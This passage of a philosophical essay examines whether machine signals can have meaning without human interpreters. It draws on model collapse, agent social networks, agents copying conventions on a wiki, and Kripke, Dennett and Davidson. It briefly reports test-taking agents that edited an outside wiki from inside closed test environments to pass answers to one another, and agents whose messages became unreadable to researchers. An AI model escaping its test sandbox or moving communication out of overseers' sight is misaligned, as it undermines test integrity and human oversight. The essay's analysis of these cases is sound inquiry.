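The bargaining programs drifted because their reward didn't depend on English. A model can also deteriorate when its only task is to imitate its predecessor, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Given the start of a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Each model sees only a sample of what the previous one could write, so an expression rare enough to be missing from one sample may never return. Errors also build up from one model to the next.

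The simplest case is a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that fits many measurements. Suppose a program takes *n* pressure readings, works out their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and throws the readings away. It then draws *n* made-up readings from the curve with that mean and variance, fits a new curve to those, and so on. If one curve has variance σ², the expected variance of the next is

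σ²(1 − 1/*n*).

The variance shrinks because a sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the mean of the curve it came from. With *n* = 100, each round keeps on average 99 per cent of the variance, so 100 rounds keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 per cent. The centre of the curve also drifts. After 100 rounds it typically lies about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started, so the program's curve ends up covering a narrow range of pressures in the wrong place.

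The outcome is very different if the program keeps its data. Suppose it adds 100 made-up readings to the pile each round and fits the curve to the whole pile, including the 100 real readings it began with. In round *k* the expected variance is then multiplied by

1 − 1/(*nk*²),

which approaches 1 so quickly that about 98 per cent of the variance remains, however many rounds follow.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for a program that fits straight lines to data, and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models and image generators. Shumailov and colleagues had found much less damage when each generation's training included a tenth of the original data. Model collapse is therefore a danger mainly for systems that discard their original data.

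An outside check can also prevent collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained networks on generated answers to a problem about matrices and on generated news summaries. Selecting the better examples with a *verifier*, a separate procedure that judges them, prevented collapse even when the verifier was imperfect. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Bingji Yi and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that many rounds of training on verified data improve the estimates at first but eventually pull them towards the verifier's standard, whether or not that standard is correct.

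Collapse destroys variety before it destroys reference. If a language lost the words "heron" and "egret", "duck" could still refer to ducks. Even the strange list of jackrabbits, which gives them tails in colours they don't have, is false only if "jackrabbit" still refers to jackrabbits. If Kripke is right, surviving words can keep their links to earlier use even when many others have disappeared. Collapse threatens reference later, when it removes the differences in use that distinguish one word from another. If models came to write "jackrabbit" for every animal, their use of the word would carry no information about which animal was there. An account of meaning based on function or on relations among symbols would then have little to tie the word to jackrabbits in particular.

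### Moltbook

In these experiments, models learn from one another's output. But most agents that now talk to one another at length are language models whose networks stay fixed while they talk. The largest such group researchers have studied was on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon had over two million registered agents.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that the agents were becoming more alike. They turned each post into a vector and averaged the vectors for each day. After the first few days this average hardly changed, though individual posts remained very different. New phrases kept appearing and old ones dropping out. The agents barely adapted. Their later posts were no closer to their highest-voted earlier posts than chance would predict, and commenting on another agent's post didn't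 bring their own writing closer to it. When the researchers asked on the site which users or posts were influential, the agents' answers didn't converge and included users or posts that didn't exist.

So frequent contact isn't enough to produce a shared culture. But most of these measures track topics and phrases, and a phrase can go out of fashion without any word changing its meaning. The agents' inertia may even have kept their meanings steady, because an agent that isn't influenced by its neighbours goes on using "leak" the way it learned to in training. Those meanings could still shift if developers trained the next models on the agents' posts.

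It is also unclear how much of Moltbook was machines talking among themselves. In its first days, agents appeared to be founding a religion and inventing a private language. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of agents' posts to estimate human involvement. The software woke each agent on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, so very irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting the agent. Of six phenomena that went viral, none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly, one with an account with a mixed pattern, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify.

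A 44-hour shutdown provided a further test because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Timing is still an uncertain sign of human involvement in any single account, since technical faults can also make posting irregular, and the other signs Li examined were only weakly related to timing. But the most striking stories from Moltbook are poor evidence of what machines do without human involvement.

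### Copied names on a wiki

A better record comes from a small German wiki that wasn't built for agents. In June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test found that they could edit the wiki from inside their closed test environments. The test had several rounds and required figures from public statistics sites, and the agents began leaving questions and answers for one another on the wiki. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so a convention could survive only if it was recorded on the wiki's pages.

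*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the usernames of 1,201 agents that had written on pages about the test. The agents could choose any name, but they built theirs from a few pieces, such as "Helper" and "Scout". If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. The pieces went in and out of fashion, and about two of the five most popular changed from one day to the next.

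The agents chose their wording in a similar way. For example, some wrote "R4" for the fourth round of a task and others wrote "#4". De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 such pairs of competing forms, A and B. If ρ is the share of A among the uses already on a page, the probability that the next agent writes A is

*P*(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

Here μ_A is the probability of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the probability of writing B when it contains only A. These numbers represent the agents' own habits. If both are zero, agents only copy, and the page has no tendency to move back after chance or an early visitor tilts it towards one form. Otherwise, A's share of the page tends towards μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), whatever the first visitor wrote.

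The two numbers added up to 0.28 on average for habits such as capitalisation, 0.23 for near-synonyms, and 0.09 for names coined on the wiki. The habits presumably come from training on human text. If so, the totals roughly measure how strongly that training pulled the agents back towards familiar usage, and the pull was weak for new words. When the page and the most recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72 per cent of the time, so each page was fairly consistent but pages differed from one another.

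"R4" and "#4" refer to the same round, so a page could switch from one to the other without changing what its messages were about. A wrong answer could also spread by copying, which would matter more. An agent that relied on the page would pass on the error, which it could have found by looking up the figure on the statistics site.

### Emergence World

The simulated towns where agents coined "clean null" belong to Emergence World, a platform built by the company Emergence. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that tests lasting minutes or hours are a poor guide to agents that will run for weeks, partly because behaviour can drift. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, describes the second run, which placed ten agents in each of eight worlds for 16 days. The worlds had the same rules, but seven each ran on a different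 model and the eighth ran on a mixture.

Within days, the researchers could not understand about 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini world, 50 per cent in the GPT world and just over 40 per cent in the Claude world. With Qwen and Mistral, the figure stayed below 5 per cent for almost the whole run, so long conversation among agents doesn't always make their language unreadable.

A message can also have a stable meaning even if people can't read it. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) explains that "cold hands" seems to mean independent reviewers, which would mean the paper improved with each of three reviews. SmarterArticles reasonably calls this compression, since a reader who learns the parts can work out the whole. Other messages may have had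 less meaning to recover. Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that some used technical jargon without a clear referent.

Some expressions caught on. Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers" about 5,000 times as a warning that past behaviour would count against an agent, and agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the result. But these totals don't show whether "cold read" meant the same on the last day as on the third. Checking that would require comparing early and late uses in the full transcripts, which Emergence had not released by late September. Each world also ran only once, so we don't know whether the same model would again produce expressions as opaque or as lasting.

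### Which corrections have worked?

Human data has the best record so far. It kept one of the bargaining programs close to English, limited model collapse, and probably explains the habits that resisted copying on the wiki. People produced the data, but nobody has to keep interpreting it for it to have these effects. A stored collection of text would constrain a new model in the same way after the people who wrote it had died, but it would contain no information about later changes.

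Success at a task keeps a signal useful for that task, but can leave everything else about the signal free to change. The bargaining programs kept making good deals while their English deteriorated. For the programs at the tank, success would keep the meaning of "stale" stable only if success depended on the water's age. A sensor that measured how long the water had stood could provide that test without people. But there is much less evidence about how well sensors keep meanings stable over many generations. None of these long-running groups depended on sensors, and the photographs that reduced drift in translation came from people.

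Proof checkers are the strictest of these corrections, but they check only whether a proof is valid, not whether its definitions mean what people intend. People designed the proof checker Lean, but its kernel could keep checking machines' proofs without people.

Other models have helped when they had evidence besides one another's messages, such as the calculation that exposed a false lemma during the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents on the wiki mostly copied the wording in front of them, and the newcomers at the tank would do the same with "stale". A thousand more programs trained on the same messages would only make the mistake harder to notice, but one program with a clock and a record of when the tank last filled could correct it.

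## Does it take a human interpreter?

The program with the clock can correct the others only if there is a right way to use "stale". People who think meaning depends on humans may say that humans set this standard by interpreting "stale" as *standing for more than a week*. But, like a decision that "Tank" refers to the tank, this interpretation would already have to be about something. If it could be about something only through a further interpretation, that interpretation would need another, and so on without end.

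Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this difficulty about rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If we had to interpret a rule before we could follow it, any action would fit the rule on some interpretation and break it on another, so the rule wouldn't require anything. In section 201, he concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people show it when they follow the rule or break it. For example, a walker who has learned to use signposts turns the way the arm points without first consulting a rule about how to read them.

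If Wittgenstein is right, interpretation can't give every symbol its meaning, because it has to stop at something that has meaning without being interpreted. But that could still be something only humans have.

### When 68 + 57 is 5

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines a man who has never added a number as large as 57. He works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells him that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" he has always meant *quus*:

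*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The suggestion is crazy, but Kripke asks which fact about the man makes it false. His past answers fit quus as well as plus. He may remember learning to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He is disposed to answer 125, but he is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, so the answer he would give isn't always the correct one. A feeling or a mental picture won't help either, unless he already knows how to apply it to 68 and 57.

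An adding machine's parts determine what it will print, but machines jam and wear out. Kripke points out that whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. The standard for correct output therefore comes from a human, but the designer is in the same position as the man. If nothing settles whether the designer meant plus, the designer's intentions can't settle what counts as a malfunction.

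A natural reply, which seems true, is that people know directly that they mean plus, without working it out from evidence. But this doesn't identify the fact they know. If the fact is that conscious understanding has content of its own, then meaning depends on consciousness, not interpretation.

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as giving up the search for a fact about the individual that makes it true that he means plus. On this reading, Wittgenstein instead describes when people are entitled to say that somebody means plus. They say that a child does once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and if she later answers 5 to 68 + 57, they tell her that she has made a mistake. On this view, a person considered in isolation has no way of being right that differs from seeming right to himself.

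Suppose a hundred programs add up deliveries of water and check one another's sums. When one program's totals keep differing from the rest, the others mark it "doesn't mean plus" and ignore it until it has retrained. These programs agree in their answers and correct one another, and it is hard to see what else Kripke's account requires of a community. One could object that the mark is only another output and that only people can see it as a judgement about meaning. But the sceptic can raise the same objection to human correction, since a teacher's "No, that's wrong" could equally be called only another noise.

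Agreement has limits in both communities. People have done only finitely many sums, so their answers also fit some quus-like function that differs from addition only at numbers nobody has reached. Kripke accepts that no fact about the community rules this out. If agreement were the only standard, the programs that all came to use "stale" for warm water couldn't have been wrong, nor could ten people who made the same change.

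Millikan thinks that biological purposes can supply a standard that depends on neither a community nor an interpretation. Her example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. A different rule could fit every chase so far and differ from this one only at a speed that no male has yet met. But Millikan argues that earlier males caught females because they conformed to the first rule, so hoverflies have the purpose of following that one. The sceptic will say that the second rule explains the catches equally well. To answer that, Millikan needs something like Lewis's view that some properties really are more natural than others, which would help machines as much as flies or people.

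### A coin machine in Panama

If a machine's states get their meaning from people's purposes, a new owner can change what those states mean. Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) gives the example of a *two-bitser*, the device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state, Q, which we can take to mean that a US quarter is present. A worthless metal disc of the right kind can also put it into Q, and then it has made a mistake.

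Someone then ships the two-bitser to Panama, where quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 are made of the same stock as US quarters, so the device can't tell the two coins apart. Suppose the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. Nothing inside it has changed, but the same state now means that a *quarter-balboa* is present, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. If the device had instead arrived by accident, Dennett thinks its first acceptance there would have meant nothing, but later ones could have meant something once the people in charge saw that it was useful and began using it.

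Most philosophers would accept this about a coin machine. Dennett then imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you go to sleep in a capsule and have a robot carry it around until 2401. Because you can't steer while you sleep, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for you. Someone could still insist that the robot's meaning is only borrowed, because you built it to protect you. But Richard Dawkins describes people as survival machines that natural selection built for their genes. Dennett concludes that human meaning is borrowed too, from natural selection.

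Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived meaning, but he didn't think the same was true of people. His *Against Darwinism* compares natural selection with Granny, who grows zinnias to sell. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but Granny selects them for their price, because she has the market in mind. Fodor argues that natural selection has no mind, so it can't have selected frogs for snapping at flies rather than at dark dots. Searle similarly objects that Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from nature. If they are right, nothing can derive its meaning from natural selection.

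Dennett answered an earlier attack, Fodor's *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996), in *Granny versus mother nature*. He agrees that natural selection doesn't represent anything. But Darwin explained how living things could come gradually from things that weren't alive, and Dennett thinks meaning can come from the meaningless in the same way.

This reply saves the part of Dennett's argument that matters for machines, but it makes "borrowed" misleading, because if natural selection has no meaning of its own, there was nothing to borrow. Human meaning comes from a history that began with nobody meaning anything, and a machine could have such a history too. Fred Dretske came close to agreeing. He told Dennett that people could build an artefact that acquired meaning of its own, presumably by learning, but not one that had it as soon as it was built.

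Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, finds a different weakness in Dennett's argument. A programmer's design explains why a computer works as it does, but some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains why an organism has its traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only the one with a helpful mutation survives. The survivor's daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if the other offspring had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes build up over many generations. That seems right for something as complicated as a mind, but Nanay is right that Dennett's argument depends on selection explaining traits.

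Dennett's view of functions may offer more help to a defender of human interpretation. He thinks that when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about which is correct. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces her disagreement with him to this point. Dennett thinks we discover nature's purposes by interpreting them, so we always have some freedom in how we interpret them.

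If functions existed only in somebody's interpretation, meaning would need an interpreter. But Dennett also thinks that there were reasons in nature before anyone could state them. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest for a reason it doesn't know. So interpretation could at most decide between functions where the history leaves the choice open, and nothing in Dennett's account rules out a machine doing that.

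### Two observers and one leak

Davidson, who invented Swampman, gave interpretation a larger role. He asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker without knowing what any of the speaker's words mean. As Denson (2025) explains in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, we need to know a lot about what a speaker believes to understand what she says, but we learn what she believes mostly by understanding what she says. Davidson's solution is to find out which sentences she accepts as true and assume that she is right about most things. If programs send "k7" whenever water escapes, an engineer should first interpret the signal as *water is escaping*, rather than suppose that it means *all is well* and that the programs are always wrong.

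Davidson later argued that a thought can be about something in the world only if there is a second creature. When a child learns to say "table", the causes of the word include the table, the light reaching her eyes and the nerves that respond to it. Her teacher responds to both the table and the child. If we trace the causes of the child's response and the teacher's, the two lines meet at the table. Davidson called this *triangulation*. He thought that without it, nothing would determine which cause the child's word was about, and she would have no idea that she could be mistaken.

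A second program with a different kind of sensor can help settle whether "k7" is about escaping water or a sensor reading. Suppose one program has a moisture sensor on the floor and another has a microphone on the pipe. The first sends "k7" when the floor is wet and the second when the pipe hisses, but escaping water causes both. If only one of them sends the signal, that is a reason to check for a mistake. Two programs with the same kind of sensor would have much less evidence to use. The image networks that could play their guessing game with random noise were partners too, but they received the same sort of input and settled on differences that had nothing to do with beavers.

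Even with different sensors, the two signals can share more than one cause, because the frost that cracked the pipe also caused both signals. Davidson could answer that genuine triangulation requires two creatures that interpret each other, and so can tell which cause they are both talking about. This is a good reply to the view that any two sensors are enough. It excludes frogs, and probably programs that can send only "k7" and "m2". But nothing in the argument requires either interpreter to be human.

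### Removing what is peculiar to humans

Theories of meaning may favour humans only because philosophers developed them with humans in mind. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit takes in about 100,000 numbers about her, including her number of Twitter followers, and gives her a credit score of 550. The bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness.

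The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but that doesn't answer her question. It can also tell her that engineers trained the network by adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given in millions of earlier cases. Trained on other examples, the same network could have learned to identify people's favourite films.

Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies in facts outside the network, such as this history. Like Kripke, they are externalists, but they argue that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on humans. The first namings and later speakers' intentions in Kripke's theory may be just the human ways of connecting a word with something and preserving the connection. If so, a theory of meaning should state the general requirement and allow machines to meet it in other ways, just as a theory of clocks shouldn't require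 a pendulum.

Removing too many conditions would lead back to the crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it and is never wrong. We therefore need a reason for keeping some conditions and dropping others. Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring the theory that would give interpreters the most knowledge. That brings interpreters back, but only as a way to choose between theories, and they could presumably be machines.

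Human assessors supplied the scores SmartCredit learned from, so it doesn't show that machines can mean anything without people. For "k7", the record of water lost and saved would have to replace the assessors' scores.

### Must a language be translatable into ours?

In 1974, Davidson offered what may be the best argument for giving our own language a special place. He was responding to thinkers who had suggested that communities organise the world so differently that their languages can't be translated into one another. Davidson argued that if we could translate nothing of what a community said, we would have no reason to regard its noises as speech. We can make sense of partial failures of translation, but only against a background we understand.

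Denson and M. Beatrice Fazi disagree about whether this applies to language models. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), Fazi argued that a language model builds its own representational reality. The model has no access to the outside world, but the relations among its representations form a coherent whole that doesn't rely on human interpretation. Denson objects that we can't make sense of this separate world. When a chatbot invents a citation, we can recognise the mistake only because we take most of its output to be about the world we share. Denson thinks that models do refer to our shared world, and that the people who wrote the training text serve as their senses.

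In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), Fazi replies that the invented citation is a mistake only from the reader's point of view. The model has produced a probable continuation, as it always does. Fazi argues that people and machines exchange text, but not necessarily its meaning. On this view, there are three worlds, one belonging to humans, one to machines, and one they share. Fazi also thinks Davidson was wrong to treat understanding as translation, since people can overcome failures of translation through practice and immersion.

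That last point is a good one. The newcomers who learned the medical code for the sick alien picked it up by using it, though they also knew English. But Fazi goes further, saying that an output is true from the model's perspective if it is coherent with the model's own representations. *Denotation Without Answerability* discusses "Matter of Bourguignon", a nonexistent legal case cited in a lawyer's brief. The citation fits well with other legal writing but is false. A model with access to a database of cases could discover this itself, so the citation isn't a mistake only from a human reader's perspective.

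Davidson's argument supports the access claim, that only comparison with human language can show what a symbol means. It doesn't support the upkeep claim, because a clay tablet can be translatable even when nobody is translating it. It doesn't support the origin claim either, since "k7" has no human source and seems fairly easy to translate. And "our" language is whichever one the interpreter speaks, so a community of machines could use the same argument to conclude that English counts as a language only if they can translate it into theirs.

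Denson's view supports the origin claim more strongly, but only for models that learned from human text, because machines with their own sensors don't need people to sense the world for them.

### Who has a say over "consent"?

Some words matter to people in a way that "k7" doesn't. Suppose the programs that schedule operations at a hospital send one another the message "patient consents". At first they send it only when a patient has agreed. Most patients who don't answer a reminder later agree, so over the years the programs start sending the message whenever a patient hasn't objected. All the programs now use the message in the same way, but a patient who had an operation she never agreed to can still truly say that she didn't consent.

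The surgeon operates because she takes the message to contain the public word "consent", with its usual legal and moral consequences. While the message has that role, the programs can't make it correct simply by agreeing on a new use, even if one could say they now have a different word with the same spelling. Patients have a say over "consent" because the word protects their choices, whereas experts on elms have authority because they know more about trees. Patients would still have that say if a program could predict their choices better than they could.

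*Denotation Without Answerability* makes a similar point about the invented case. A language model's sentence can refer or fail to refer to a real case, whether or not the model counts as a speaker. But the lawyer has to answer for the citation. Her profession requires her to find and read the case, and can punish her if she doesn't.

These examples support a modest claim. When machines use a word that has consequences for people, it will reliably keep its public meaning only if people can object to misuse and have their objections count. But this claim is about who may change a shared word, and a changed word still means something. The hospital's programs are dangerous because their message has a clear new meaning, *the patient hasn't objected*, which the surgeon doesn't know about. If everyone died, no one could object, but "consent" in the old records would still mean consent.

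### Is comparison our only evidence?

Someone who thinks meaning needs human interpreters can also argue that comparison with human language is our only evidence of what machines mean. An engineer can find out by experiment what a signal depends on, but she still has to state the result in her own language. Dennett thinks his robot's reports about its own states would probably be the best evidence we could easily get of what those states mean, but we would have to understand the robot first.

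This supports the access claim for humans, who have to start from their own language, but not the other two claims. Astronomers need telescopes to study distant stars, but the stars would exist without telescopes.

A program trained on human text could watch the pipes and translate "k7" into English even after all humans were gone. One that had never encountered English would have to start from its own signals, and might have as much trouble interpreting our word "leak" as we first had with "k7".
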